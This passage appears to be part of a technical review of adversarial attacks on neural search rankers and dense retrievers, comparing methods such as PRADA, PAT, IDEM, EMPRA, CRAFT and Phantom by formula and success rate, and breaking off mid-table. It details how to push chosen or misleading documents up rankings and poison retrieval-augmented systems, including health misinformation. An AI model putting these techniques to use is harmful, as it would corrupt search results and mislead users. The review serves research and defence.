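Wei and colleagues use gradients in a similar way against dense retrievers. They found that swapping a few words did little for a target on an unrelated subject, so SentAttack begins with a much larger change. It uses the substitute to encode the documents from its repeated searches and groups them into clusters. Then it attaches the document at the centre of a cluster to the target and swaps synonyms in the combined text $\tilde{d}$ to reduce

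$$\lambda\,\lVert e_{\tilde d} - c \rVert_2^2 + (1-\lambda)\bigl(1 - \cos(e_{\tilde d}, e_q)\bigr)$$

where $e_{\tilde d}$ and $e_q$ are the substitute's vectors for the text and the query, $c$ is the cluster's centre, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term keeps the text close to documents that the victim already returns, and the second moves it towards the query. Much of the adversarial document is therefore text that the victim itself supplied, and Wei and colleagues don't require the change to escape a reader's notice.

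### Choosing among ready-made sentences

In PRADA and PAT, the substitute's gradients determine which words the attack considers. If the gradients are misleading, the attack considers the wrong words. *Towards Imperceptible Document Manipulations against Neural Ranking Models* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem with a method called IDEM, which generates the text with an ordinary language model and uses the substitute only to choose from the results.

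IDEM uses the language model BART, which was trained to fill gaps in text. IDEM gives BART the query, a short opening phrase, a gap and then the target document. BART fills the gap with words that fit both sides, which tends to produce a sentence connecting the query's subject with the document's. This step does not optimize for rank. IDEM repeats the step until it has 100 or 500 different sentences, each at most 12 words long.

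It then tries every sentence in every position. A document of four sentences has five places for a new one, so 500 sentences give 2,500 candidate documents. IDEM scores each by

$$\alpha \cdot coh + (1-\alpha) \cdot rel$$

where $rel$ is the substitute's relevance score and $coh$ is a coherence score from BERT, averaged over the joins before and after the new sentence when it stands in the middle. IDEM first rescales both to run from 0 to 1.

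The weight $\alpha$ on coherence depends on how far the document has to move up the ranking. Chen and colleagues used 0.5 for targets that started between ranks 51 and 100, and 0.1 for the five lowest-ranked of 1,000. For example, if one candidate has a coherence of 0.9 and a relevance of 0.4, and another has a coherence of 0.3 and a relevance of 0.9, the first scores higher at $\alpha = 0.5$ (0.65 to 0.60), but the second scores higher at $\alpha = 0.1$ (0.84 to 0.45).

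In Chen and colleagues' main example, the query is about the age at which a baby can ride in a carrier on a parent's back. The target passage, originally ranked 88th, recommends slings and front carriers but doesn't mention age. IDEM raised it to 9th by adding a sentence claiming that a child of any age can wear shoes with a sling. The sentence is grammatical and mentions both age and a sling, but it doesn't help a parent answer the question.

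The attack was stronger when it had more sentences to choose from. With a substitute trained on the victim's lists for 6,837 queries, going from 100 sentences to 500 raised the top-10 rate from 77.9% to 87.4% for the higher-ranked targets, and from 41.4% to 54.3% for the lowest. The choice of language model mattered even more. With 100 sentences and the same substitute and scoring, using a version of GPT-2 trained to fill gaps lowered the rate for higher-ranked targets from 77.9% to 45.7%. IDEM was also faster than PRADA and PAT. With 100 sentences per document, it made 5,000 adversarial documents in 11.3 hours on a single graphics processor.

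Chen and colleagues argue that, for this purpose, the substitute only has to recognize which sentences contain information that looks relevant, such as words from the query, and doesn't need to rank like the victim. IDEM also has fewer chances than PAT to exploit the substitute's errors, because it chooses among only a few thousand documents, each with one fluent added sentence about the query's subject.

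However, the substitute did affect where IDEM put its sentence. With a substitute trained on the victim's result lists, IDEM put 83.9% of the sentences for the higher-ranked targets at the very front of the document, where transformer rankers tend to give text more weight. The share was 22.3% with a substitute trained only on Natural Questions.

*EMPRA* (2024) shifts the vectors of the document's sentences towards material related to the query and generates new text from the shifted vectors. It does not rely on a substitute for this step.

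### Practising on the substitute

PRADA changes single words, while PAT and IDEM add a phrase or a sentence. Liu, de Rijke and colleagues suspected that the best change differs from document to document and often mixes edits of different sizes. Edits come in three sizes and can go in dozens of places, so there are too many combinations to test one by one. RL-MARA therefore uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and gradually comes to favor those that earn higher rewards.

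Training of this kind takes a great many attempts. Liu, de Rijke and colleagues note that sending them all to the victim might arouse suspicion, so the substitute provides the feedback instead. After each edit, the program receives the reward

$$r_t = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the substitute's score falls} \\[4pt] \dfrac{\tilde f(q,d_t) - \tilde f(q,d_{t-1})}{|p_t|} + \beta\,(r_{sim} + r_{flu}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

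Here $\tilde f$ is the substitute's score, $d_{t-1}$ and $d_t$ are the document before and after the edit, and $|p_t|$ is the number of words the edit uses. The other two numbers are ChatGPT's ratings, from 0 to 1, of how similar the document still is to the original and how fluently it reads. The weight $\beta$ is 0.2.

A one-word swap that raises the score by 0.3, with ratings of 0.9 and 0.9, earns $0.3 + 0.36 = 0.66$. A new ten-word sentence that raises the score by 1.5, with ratings of 0.7 and 0.8, earns $0.15 + 0.30 = 0.45$. The method divides the score increase by length because a sentence uses more of the attacker's 25-word allowance. But this heavily penalizes sentences. Ten separate swaps that together raised the score by the same 1.5 would earn ten times as much for that increase, before the method discounts later rewards.

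RL-MARA uses two neural networks. The first takes the substitute's gradient at each word and marks the word as a place for a word edit, a phrase edit, a sentence edit or no edit. Existing attacks then write the possible edits. PRADA handles words, PAT handles sentences, and PLAT handles phrases by generating alternatives with BART. The second network picks from these edits one at a time until it reaches the limit of 25 words.

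Mixing edits of different sizes worked better than using only one size. Liu, de Rijke and colleagues tested this against RankLLM, the ranker trained on ChatGPT's orderings, by attacking the five lowest-ranked documents in lists of 100. RL-MARA brought 34.3% of them into the top ten, compared with 21.8% for IDEM. RL-MARA's figure fell to 21.2% when it could use only one size of edit per document, and to 27.0% when it had to use all three sizes in every document, so part of the gain came from choosing the mixture to suit the document.

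The researchers describe the test as one more pass over the full dataset with the two networks frozen, so RL-MARA was apparently trained on the same documents it was tested on. This is less of a problem than it would be in most machine learning, because a real attacker can also train on the target document for as long as the substitute is available. But the results don't show how well the trained networks would handle a document they had never seen.

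RL-MARA relies on the substitute for more steps than the other attacks do. It uses the substitute's gradients to choose where to edit, and the substitute's scores to guide the wording and determine the reward. If the substitute overrates a certain kind of phrase, training will repeatedly reward that phrase, whether or not the victim would rank the document higher.

### How much of PRADA's success comes from the substitute?

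PRADA uses both the substitute's gradients and live rank checks on the victim, so its success rate alone doesn't show which of them makes the attack succeed. Wu and colleagues tested this by removing parts of the method. One variant changes random words instead of the important ones. Another shifts the word vectors in random directions, so the choice of synonym no longer depends on the gradient. A third drops both the synonym search and the live checks, and replaces each important word with the word nearest to its shifted vector. The fourth is the same as the third, but shifts the vectors in random directions.

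| Words to change | Direction of the shift | Synonyms and live rank checks | Success on documents | Success on passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by gradient | By gradient | Yes | 96.7% | 91.4% |
| Random | By gradient | Yes | 86.1% | 87.1% |
| Chosen by gradient | Random | Yes | 94.7% | 90.2% |
| Chosen by gradient | By gradient | No | 39.6% | 47.8% |
| Chosen by gradient | Random | No | 5.8% | 10.6% |

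When PRADA can test each word on the victim, it works almost as well without the direction of the substitute's gradients. Replacing that direction with random shifts lowered success on documents by two percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Without the live tests, the same replacement lowered success from 39.6% to 5.8%, which shows that the gradients do carry information about the victim.

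This is partly because the success rate counts even a gain of one place. With the checks, the document can never end up lower than it started, and one helpful swap out of 50 is enough. If each swap had only a 5% chance of helping, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 50 would help would be $1 - 0.95^{50}$, or about 92%. The variants without checks keep all their changes, including the harmful ones.

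The variant whose success rate fell from 96.7% to 39.6% drops both the checks and the restriction to synonyms, so it may replace an important word with something unrelated. The fall therefore can't be attributed to the checks alone. Wu and colleagues don't report a version that drops only the checks. They also don't report one that keeps the checks and drops the substitute entirely, since even the variant with random shifts uses gradients to decide which words to change. Choosing the words at random lowered the success rate more than random shifts did, by about ten points on documents. If the two losses added up, a version with no substitute would still succeed about 84% of the time.

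The success rates on long documents also need some caution because random words can often raise a document's rank. One of Wu and colleagues' simple baselines replaces the first 50 words of a document with random words, without using a substitute or live checks. It raised the rank of 65.9% of the documents, compared with 39.6% for gradients without checks. On passages, where the baseline replaced 20 words, it raised only 9.3%. Moving a long document up by one place is evidently not hard, so the comparison on passages is probably the better guide to what the gradients add.

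Chen and colleagues' experiments give some idea of how well PRADA works on transfer alone. They describe the word replacement in their PRADA runs as relying on the substitute, which suggests that they made no live checks. With their best substitute, PRADA raised 77.9% of the passages that started between ranks 51 and 100, but only 3.5% reached the top ten. A lack of live checks may not be the only reason that 77.9% is below Wu and colleagues' 91.4%, because Chen and colleagues also attacked a different victim, MiniLM, and their targets started lower on average.

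PRADA is therefore partly a direct search on the victim. It uses the substitute to find candidate words and the victim to choose which ones to keep, so its 96.7% figure does not measure transfer alone.

### Which attacks test transfer alone

Wu and colleagues attacked nine documents for each of 200 queries, with up to 50 swaps per document, which could require as many as 90,000 live checks. Each check takes a fraction of a second in the laboratory, but on the open web the attacker would have to publish a new version of the page and wait for the engine to crawl it every time.

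| Attack | What it takes from the substitute | What it changes | Live rank checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | Gradients | Swaps up to 50 words (20 in passages) | After every swap |
| PAT | Gradients and scores | Adds six words | None |
| SentAttack | Vectors and gradients | Adds a document, then swaps synonyms | None |
| IDEM | Scores | Adds one sentence of up to 12 words | None |
| RL-MARA | Gradients, scores and rewards | Edits or adds up to 25 words | None described |

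RL-MARA's entry is less certain than the others because its word swaps come from PRADA. Liu, de Rijke and colleagues say the substitute guides these borrowed attacks, and they used a substitute to avoid querying the victim frequently. SentAttack also sends the victim many queries while preparing a document, but it does so only to collect text and never submits a draft to see where it would rank.

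An attacker can also use the victim's feedback earlier, to train the model that writes the text. *Led to Mislead* (2026) describes an attack that builds a set of adversarial texts using the victim's actual responses, then trains language models on them. The trained model writes the text for a new document in one pass, without a substitute or further queries to the victim. Its training data reflects how the victim responds to altered text, information that a substitute trained on ordinary result lists lacks.

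## Does copying the victim make the attack stronger?

An attacker can write adversarial documents without copying the victim, either by using a ranker trained on public data or by using no ranker at all. Researchers test what copying adds by running the same attack with and without a substitute and comparing the results.

### PAT with the right copy, another copy and no copy

Liu and colleagues made this comparison for PAT. For each of 100 queries, they took the five passages that the victim had ranked last out of 1,000 and used PAT to add six words to the start of each. Each test covered 500 passages, so one percentage point is five passages.

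| Triggers written with | Tested on | Top 20 | Top 50 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of MiniLM | The copy itself | 9.4% | 15.6% | 25.8% |
| Copy of MiniLM | MiniLM | 4.6% | 10.2% | 15.2% |
| Copy of BERT-Large | MiniLM | 0.6% | 3.8% | 6.0% |
| Ranker trained on public labels | MiniLM | not given | 2.4% | not given |
| Copy of BERT-Large | The copy itself | 6.6% | 14.2% | 22.0% |
| Copy of BERT-Large | BERT-Large | 7.2% | 14.4% | 21.6% |
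| Copy of MiniLM | BERT-Large | 7.0% | 13.2% | 19.4% |

The ranker trained on public labels had the same design as the copies, but it learned from MS MARCO's human judgements instead of MiniLM's results. Its triggers brought 12 of the 500 passages (2.4%) into MiniLM's top 50, while the triggers from MiniLM's own copy brought in 51 (10.2%). Liu and colleagues conclude that imitation considerably improves transfer. The gap may be even wider, because elsewhere in the paper they describe some top-100 figures as top-50 ones. If they did the same with the 2.4%, it should be compared with the copy's top-100 figure of 15.2%.

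Against MiniLM, copying a different ranker was hardly better than copying none. Triggers from the copy of BERT-Large got 19 passages into the top 50, compared with 12 for triggers from the public-label ranker, and a difference that small could be chance. This suggests that an attack on MiniLM needs a copy of MiniLM. But against BERT-Large, the choice of which ranker to copy made little difference. Triggers from the copy of MiniLM got 66 passages into the top 50, and triggers from the copy of BERT-Large got 72. The paper gives no result for the public-label triggers against BERT-Large.

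The public-label ranker may also have produced weaker triggers because it was worse at ranking. Its mean reciprocal rank on MS MARCO was 34.4, compared with 36.2 for the copy of BERT-Large and 38.3 for the copy of MiniLM. The share of passages reaching MiniLM's top 50 rose in the same order, from 2.4% to 3.8% to 10.2%. A fairer test would use a public ranker as good as the copy, such as DistilBERT-CAT.

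Liu and colleagues also ran an older attack called semantic collisions on another BERT ranker trained on the same public labels. The most aggressive version brought 13.4% of its passages into that ranker's top 100, but only 1.8% into BERT-Large's and none into MiniLM's. Liu and colleagues take this as further evidence that attacks transfer only when the substitute imitates the victim. However, a version restricted to natural-sounding text brought 9.1% into the ranker's top 100 and 8.2% into BERT-Large's, so some of the effect evidently carries over without any copying, though the average gain fell from 608 places to 298.

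The introduction to their paper gives a much higher figure for PAT. It states that the triggers raise nearly 98% of the lowest passages and bring nearly 40% of them into the top 100. The closest results in the tables, 40.0% on BERT-Large and 39.6% on the copy of MiniLM, are for the variant without the fluency and coherence terms. On both victims, the full attack brought about half as many passages into the top 100.

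### EMPRA with six different rankers

*EMPRA* allows a broader comparison because its attack can work with any ranker. The 2024 version used only MS MARCO queries, and the 2026 journal version added two sets of 200 queries from the TREC Deep Learning Track.

EMPRA writes one new sentence and adds it to the target document. It starts from a sentence already in the document and moves that sentence's vector towards an anchor, which is a text closely related to the query. There are three anchors: the query itself, the victim's top result, and the sentence in the top result that is most similar to the starting sentence. Each step is

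$$e_{t+1} = e_t + \eta \cdot \operatorname{clip}\bigl(\nabla \cos(e_t, a),\; -\epsilon,\; \epsilon\bigr)$$

where $e_t$ is the sentence's vector after $t$ steps, $a$ is the anchor's vector, and the gradient $\nabla$ gives the direction in which their similarity grows fastest. The clip function limits every number in the gradient to the range from $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$. With $\eta$ at 0.1 and $\epsilon$ at 0.01, no number in the vector can change by more than 0.001 per step, so after 25 steps the vector is still fairly close to where it started. A language model then writes a sentence to match the new vector.

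A three-sentence passage yields nine new sentences, one for each combination of sentence and anchor, and each new sentence can go in four places. EMPRA scores the resulting 36 candidates much as IDEM does, weighting coherence and relevance equally. The relevance score can come from a substitute or a public model.

In one example, the query is whether anyone can take prenatal vitamins. The target passage describes what the vitamins contain, and MiniLM ranked it 91st. EMPRA added a sentence saying that anyone can take one during pregnancy, and the passage rose to first place. IDEM's version, which added a garbled claim that children cannot take the vitamins, came second. *EMPRA* also reports logical consistency, on which IDEM's passage scored 97.2%. But this measure only checks that the altered passage still supports the original text, so an attacker can add a false statement without lowering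 the score much.

To test how much the substitute matters, the team ran EMPRA against MiniLM using six different rankers as the substitute. They chose 1,000 MS MARCO queries and ten target documents for each: five that MiniLM had ranked between 51 and 100, and the five it had ranked last out of 1,000. The table shows each ranker's own mean reciprocal rank, followed by the share of targets that reached MiniLM's top ten. The last row is query insertion, which puts the query at the front of the document and needs no ranker.

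| Ranker used in the attack | Trained on | Ranking quality | Targets from 51–100 | Targets from 996–1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large substitute | MiniLM's results for 6,837 queries | 37.0 | 95.6% | 64.9% |
| Small substitute | MiniLM's results for 200 queries | 23.0 | 83.1% | 47.5% |
| MPNet | Natural Questions | 19.6 | 85.2% | 47.6% |
| DistilBERT | SQuAD 2.0, a reading test | 16.6 | 84.4% | 45.4% |
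| Sentence-T5 | Community questions and sentence pairs | 18.9 | 82.5% | 46.0% |
| BERT | Natural Questions | 21.0 | 74.3% | 35.1% |
| None (query insertion) | | | 86.9% | 47.8% |

All six versions of EMPRA raised more than 99% of the targets by at least one place, so the attack success rate is not useful for comparing them. The large substitute had the highest top-10 rate, beating the best public model by about 10 percentage points on the easier targets and 17 on the harder ones.

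The small substitute, trained on result lists for 200 queries, did no better than most of the public models. Using lists for 6,837 queries made the attack clearly stronger. The team tested no number in between, so their results don't show how many queries an attacker needs before copying helps.

The paper concludes that the gain may not justify training a substitute, since engines change and the attacker would have to train it again. This seems reasonable for documents already in the top 100, where the attack reaches 85.2% without any copying, but less convincing for documents at the bottom of the list, where copying adds 17 points.

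A public model's ranking quality did not reliably predict how useful it was for the attack. DistilBERT had the lowest ranking quality of the six models but gave nearly the best result of any public model, while BERT had the highest ranking quality of the four public models and gave the weakest attack. The team still chose BERT to represent public models in the rest of their experiments because of its ranking quality. In those experiments, replacing the substitute with BERT lowers EMPRA's result by 21 points on the easier targets, twice the drop there would be with MPNet.

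The description of the six runs is not fully consistent. The paper says repeatedly that EMPRA generates its text independently of the ranker, which would mean that the ranker only selects among finished sentences. But when it presents these results, it says that each model used a different embedding space during generation. If so, the sentences available for selection may also have differed between runs.

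The attack stayed strong even when relevance counted for just 5% of the total score, but it weakened when relevance was removed. This is probably because most candidates have similar coherence scores, so even a small weight on relevance determines which one is chosen.

### How much other attacks lose without a substitute

*EMPRA* also tests earlier attacks with both the large substitute and the public BERT model. These include Brittle-BERT and AttChain. Brittle-BERT uses gradients to choose up to 12 words to add to the front of the document, without requiring them to read well. AttChain has a language model rewrite the document over several rounds, using higher-ranked documents as a guide.

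The team then tested the finished documents on two more rankers, ELECTRA and DistilRoBERTa. Both were trained on MS MARCO's training labels but are built on different language models from MiniLM. The substitute had not been trained on either ranker's results. The table shows how many of the easier targets reached the top ten.

| Attack | Ranker used | On MiniLM | On ELECTRA | On DistilRoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
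| EMPRA | Substitute | 95.6% | 92.2% | 89.6% |
| EMPRA | Public BERT | 74.3% | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| IDEM | Substitute | 87.4% | 85.8% | 83.2% |
| IDEM | Public BERT | 65.3% | 60.2% | 57.9% |
| Brittle-BERT | Substitute | 81.3% | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Brittle-BERT | Public BERT | 43.4% | 46.8% | 39.3% |
| AttChain | Substitute | 78.2% | 70.1% | 70.3% |
| AttChain | Public BERT | 44.2% | 40.5% | 40.7% |
| PAT | Substitute | 30.6% | 29.0% | 25.6% |
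| PAT | Public BERT | 2.7% | 3.0% | 2.5% |

The table omits PRADA, which never got more than 5% of these targets into the top ten. For PRADA and IDEM, the MiniLM results with the substitute exactly match the figures Chen and colleagues published in 2023, so they may not be an independent repetition.

PAT's results dropped most without the substitute. With the public model, it raised only 51.1% of the easier targets, by an average of two places, about what one would expect if the triggers had no effect on rank. The public model's gradients evidently gave PAT almost no information about MiniLM. The results for IDEM and EMPRA fell by only about a quarter, probably because these methods choose among fluent sentences already related to the query, and even a poor choice among those often helps.

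EMPRA's results on the two TREC query sets were similar, falling from 96.2% to 78.7% on one and from 93.9% to 78.3% on the other. With the public model, AttChain still moved about 67% of the easier targets into the top ten on both sets, much more than the 44.2% it managed on MS MARCO. The team suggests that AttChain's use of higher-ranked documents suited the TREC queries, but they didn't test this explanation.

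### What the substitute learned

The substitute's advantage over public BERT was almost as large against rankers it had never copied as against MiniLM, which it was trained to copy. Averaged over the five attacks in the table, the advantage was 28.6 points against MiniLM, 28.2 against ELECTRA and 27.1 against DistilRoBERTa. At most a point or two of it seems to come from learning MiniLM's peculiarities.

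The likely reason is that all three victims learned what counts as relevant from the same collection, MS MARCO. MiniLM had learned it from MS MARCO's labels, and the substitute learned it from MiniLM's rankings of MS MARCO passages. Public BERT had instead learned from questions about Wikipedia, and on MS MARCO it ranked only slightly better than BM25, with a mean reciprocal rank of 21.0 against 18.4. The comparison is therefore largely between a ranker trained on MS MARCO and one trained on other data.

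On this explanation, the attacker did not need to copy MiniLM, because the labels are public and so are good rankers trained on them, including MiniLM and ELECTRA. An obvious test would have been to attack MiniLM using the public ELECTRA ranker, but none of the six rankers in the experiment was a strong public model trained on MS MARCO.

The public-label result from Liu and colleagues is hard to reconcile with this. Their ranker was trained on about 2.56 million MS MARCO examples, so it had certainly been exposed to the collection. If that exposure were enough, its triggers should have worked nearly as well on MiniLM as the copy's did, but they brought only a quarter as many passages into the top 50.

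The two findings are still compatible if a copy learns MS MARCO's notion of relevance better from MiniLM's result lists, which provide many more comparisons per query, than from the human labels. The copy may then be a better MS MARCO ranker in general, and attacks built with it should also work on other rankers trained on that collection. They worked on ELECTRA and DistilRoBERTa, and on BERT-Large in Liu and colleagues' own test. This explanation also fits the poor results of BERT-Large's copy against MiniLM, because BERT-Large is a weaker ranker and a copy would learn less from its lists.

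This seems more likely than the idea that the copy mainly learned MiniLM's quirks. But the evidence for it comes from two different experiments, and the only result for a ranker trained on public labels is one percentage for one victim. PAT may also need a closer match than EMPRA or IDEM because it relies on gradients.

If the explanation is right, result lists could help an attacker more against a commercial engine than they did here. Such an engine is trained on private data, so an attacker can't download a ranker that scores relevance the same way. The engine's own results may be the best available information about how it ranks pages. Experiments with victims trained on MS MARCO can't show how much those results would help.

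### Putting the query in the document

Query insertion is a difficult baseline for all these attacks because it takes no effort and works very well. In tests by Liu and colleagues, it brought 68.4% of the lowest-ranked passages into MiniLM's top 20 and 74.0% into BERT-Large's, compared with 4.6% and 7.2% for PAT. Their paper reports identical figures for MiniLM and another ranker, so one set may be a copying error, but MiniLM's results are close to BERT-Large's and look plausible.

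In the *EMPRA* experiments, query insertion brought 86.9% of the easier targets and 47.8% of the harder ones into MiniLM's top ten. No attack using a public model beat either figure, nor did EMPRA with the small substitute. With the large substitute, EMPRA beat query insertion on both kinds of target. IDEM beat it by only half a point on the easier ones, but IDEM, AttChain and Brittle-BERT all beat it on the harder ones, with top-10 rates between 54% and 62%. Judged by rank alone, an attacker needed a good substitute to do better than pasting in the query.

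This isn't obvious from the paper's summary, which states that EMPRA consistently outperforms the baselines. Query insertion scored higher than EMPRA did with the public model, but the tables still mark those EMPRA results as significantly better than the best baseline, evidently because the comparison covers only attacks that used the same ranker.

Some of the more elaborate attacks still produce something close to query insertion. For the question about prenatal vitamins, Brittle-BERT's added text is mostly fragments of the question mixed with stray characters, and PAT's reads like a clumsy paraphrase of the question. Both passages reached first place, as did the passage with the question inserted at the front.

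Both teams reply that query insertion is easy to detect. A search engine can look for documents that contain the exact query, and a spam filter that Liu and colleagues tried caught query insertion far more often than it caught PAT. They also expect query insertion to work less well on real engines, whose rankers are trained on large numbers of logged queries, but they don't test this.

It's less clear that readers would notice. Liu and colleagues' annotators, three doctoral students with experience of language tasks, judged only 10% of the passages with an inserted query normal, compared with 70% of PAT's. The EMPRA team asked two students from outside computer science whether passages looked natural and trustworthy for the query. The students accepted 75% of the originals, 58% of EMPRA's passages, 47% of those with an inserted query and 41% of PAT's.

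In this second test, PAT was more noticeable than the query it was meant to disguise. This may be partly because the triggers were longer, at up to 12 words instead of six. The test also used only 32 target documents, so EMPRA's lead over query insertion was between three and four documents. The case for the more elaborate attacks therefore depends mainly on how they perform against automatic filters.

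### Letting a language model write the text

A capable language model can also write the adversarial text without a substitute, a public ranker or any of the victim's results. *EMPRA* tested a simple version by giving GPT-4 the query and the target document and asking it to rewrite the document to rank higher. The rewrites brought 65.0% of the easier targets and 28.7% of the harder ones into MiniLM's top ten. This was much less effective than query insertion, but the students accepted 66% of the rewritten passages as natural, the highest share for any attack.

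In *Adversarial Attacks against Neural Ranking Models via In-Context Learning*, Bigdeli, Bagheri and colleagues (2025) had language models write new documents instead of altering existing ones. This suits an attacker who wants to spread a false claim and doesn't care which page carries it. They used health questions, such as whether vitamin D can cure COVID-19, from two TREC collections in which assessors had labelled documents as helpful or harmful. They gave the language model up to three harmful documents as examples and had it write a new one for the target question. In the more general version of the attack, the examples came from unrelated questions, so the attacker needed no earlier misinformation on the subject.

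The researchers measured the share of helpful documents that each new document outranked. When GPT-4o wrote the new documents using examples from unrelated questions, the average across four rankers was about 93%. For one of those rankers, MonoT5, the score on the 2021 collection was 97.2%. DeepSeek-R1-claude3.7, an open model with 14.8 billion parameters, did about as well as GPT-4o.

The examples don't seem to explain why the documents ranked so high. In a baseline without examples, the model received only the question, its description and the position to argue, and its documents did about as well, scoring 99.2% on one ranker. Bigdeli and colleagues argue that their examples make the text harder to recognize as adversarial.

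Starting from existing text worked less well than writing a document from scratch, possibly because a new document can address the question directly throughout. When GPT-4o rewrote or paraphrased a known harmful document, the result often outranked fewer than half of the helpful documents, and in many cases it did worse than the original. When GPT-4o replaced the facts in a helpful document with false ones, the result scored between 59% and 72%.

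These percentages aren't comparable with the top-10 rates for EMPRA or PAT, because the new document was ranked only against each question's helpful and harmful documents, at most ten of each. Only 49 questions across the two collections had both kinds.

A high score also doesn't mean that the document misled anyone. On the 2020 collection, when the examples came from unrelated questions, only 67.9% of GPT-4o's documents and 31.1% of DeepSeek's took the intended false position. Yet DeepSeek's documents outranked more than 94% of the helpful ones on every ranker. The rankers placed text highly when it kept closely to the subject, whether or not it made the false claim.

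## Do the documents also fool rankers of a different kind?

In most of the experiments so far, the attacker wrote documents with one cross-encoder and tested them on another. EMPRA and IDEM lost only a few points when their documents moved from MiniLM to ELECTRA and DistilRoBERTa. But a search system may use a dense retriever, which encodes the query and the document separately, or a large language model that orders or grades passages. An attacker who sees only result lists usually doesn't know which kind of ranker produced them.

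### From one dense retriever to another

The clearest failures come from attacks on dense retrievers. In *Phantom*, Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues (2024) attacked retrieval-augmented generation systems by planting a single passage. They wanted the retriever to return it for every question containing a chosen trigger, such as "xbox", and for no other.

They wrote the passage with the gradients of Contriever, a public dense retriever. For $n$ ordinary questions $q_j$ and a trigger $t$, the loss is

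$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl[\operatorname{sim}(p, q_j) - \operatorname{sim}(p, q_j \oplus t)\bigr]$$

where $\operatorname{sim}$ is the similarity between the vectors of the passage $p$ and the question, and $\oplus$ again means joining two texts. If the passage has a similarity of 0.9 to the questions with the trigger and 0.3 to the same questions without it, the loss is −0.6. The wider the gap, the lower the loss.

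To lower the loss, they used HotFlip, which changes one token at a time. If a token has the vector $e$ and a possible replacement has the vector $e'$, the swap changes the loss by about

$$(e' - e)^{\top}\,\nabla_{e} L$$

HotFlip estimates this for every token in the vocabulary, makes the most promising swap and moves on to the next position. The tokens don't have to form a sentence, or even words. The attack needed a long string of tokens. For the trigger "xbox", the passage missed Contriever's top five for 82.3% of the questions when the string had 32 tokens, but for only 4% when it had 128. Repeating the trigger didn't work at all, so the string's effect must depend on more than word matching.

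The passages for three triggers reached Contriever's top five for about 94% of the questions. Chaudhari and colleagues then tried passages written for Contriever on other retrievers. A passage reached the top five 16% of the time on Contriever-MS, which is Contriever further trained on MS MARCO, and never on DPR or ANCE, two dense retrievers from other teams.

DPR is also vulnerable to such attacks, but mostly to different strings from those that fool Contriever-MS. When the researchers ran HotFlip on DPR's own gradients, the passages reached its top five for an average of 57% of the questions, compared with 68% for Contriever-MS.

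Changing the data made no difference. A passage written with MS MARCO questions reached Contriever's top five 100% of the time on Natural Questions. A passage's vector depends only on the model, so Contriever still places the passage close to questions that contain the trigger, even when the questions and competing passages are new. A different retriever arranges all its vectors differently and could place a string that means nothing to a reader anywhere. Contriever-MS started from Contriever's parameters, which probably explains why the attack still partly worked on it.

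Other researchers have found the same weakness. *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025) repeats a 2023 attack by Zhong and colleagues, which used HotFlip to write passages that a retriever returns for many queries. The main results held up, but the passages "lack transferability" to other retrievers. On Contriever, adversarial passages amounting to 0.01% of the collection were enough for an effective attack, even without access to training queries. That would be about 880 passages in a collection the size of MS MARCO. A string that works on only one retriever could also help an attacker identify the retriever a system uses.

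One result suggests the opposite. ChatRTX, an NVIDIA program, answers questions from files on the user's own computer, and NVIDIA doesn't disclose which retriever it uses. Chaudhari and colleagues used Contriever to write passages that ChatRTX then retrieved. One ranked first for questions about Xbox in the small collection of gaming content supplied with the program. ChatRTX retrieved another for a question about credit from a collection of roughly 50,000 emails. The researchers report examples but no success rates for ChatRTX. Its retriever may be related to Contriever, or the passages may have succeeded because they competed with fewer texts than the 8.8 million in MS MARCO.

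### Training a language model on the victim's rankings

Fluent text transfers more easily between kinds of ranker, and *Led to Mislead* tests this most broadly. Its attack, CRAFT, targets MiniLM and trains a language model in three stages to write one sentence that raises a given document's rank for a given query.

In the first stage, the language model Qwen3-32B reads the query, the target document and MiniLM's top five results, and suggests sentences to add. The program inserts each sentence at different places in the document and has MiniLM rank every version. If none reaches the top ten, Qwen3-32B receives the most successful sentences and revises them, for up to five rounds. A sentence may not contain the query or answer it directly, but must use at least five key terms from the query and the top results, or close equivalents.

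The team did this for 1,000 MS MARCO queries, each with five easier and five harder targets chosen as in the *EMPRA* experiments. It kept an example if the added sentence moved an easier target into the top ten or a harder target into the top 50, which left 5,580 examples.

In the second stage, the team trained two other language models to reproduce the successful sentences, using examples from 800 of the queries. The larger model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, produced the stronger attack, and the CRAFT figures below are for that model.

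The third stage is direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs. The model from the second stage writes several sentences for the same document, and MiniLM ranks the results. The preferred sentence $s^+$ is the one that ranks highest within the top ten. The rejected sentence $s^-$ is the best of those that miss the top ten. The loss is

$$-\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,[\log \pi(s^+) - \log \pi(s^-)]\bigr)$$

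where $\pi(s)$ is the probability that the model writes sentence $s$ for this query and document, $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how sharply the loss responds to a difference. With $\beta$ at 1, the loss is 0.69 if both sentences are equally likely and 0.13 if the preferred one is about seven times as likely. Because the rejected sentence is a near miss, the model has to learn what separates a good sentence from a slightly better one. This stage raised the share of easier targets reaching MiniLM's top ten from 25.6% to 44.5%, and the share of harder targets from 9.2% to 22.2%.

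The paper states that the finished model needs no further access to the victim, but its attack procedure contradicts this. The procedure inserts several sentences in several places, has the victim rank each version, and keeps the best one. CRAFT's results on MiniLM therefore don't measure what the trained model can do by itself. The results on other rankers still test transfer if, as seems likely, the team made these checks only on MiniLM.

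### From a cross-encoder to other kinds of ranker

The team tested CRAFT's documents on four more rankers. ELECTRA and DistilRoBERTa are cross-encoders, like MiniLM. Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B is a dense retriever, which the team used only to reorder a list of candidates. RankZephyr is a 7-billion-parameter language model that ranks twenty passages at a time. The table shows the share of targets that reached each ranker's top ten, for MS MARCO queries and for 200 queries from the 2019 TREC Deep Learning Track.

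| Ranker | MS MARCO, easier | MS MARCO, harder | TREC 2019, easier | TREC 2019, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 44.5% | 22.2% | 79.5% | 56.9% |
| ELECTRA | 43.1% | 17.0% | 76.2% | 53.7% |
| DistilRoBERTa | 43.1% | 23.5% | 72.3% | 52.6% |
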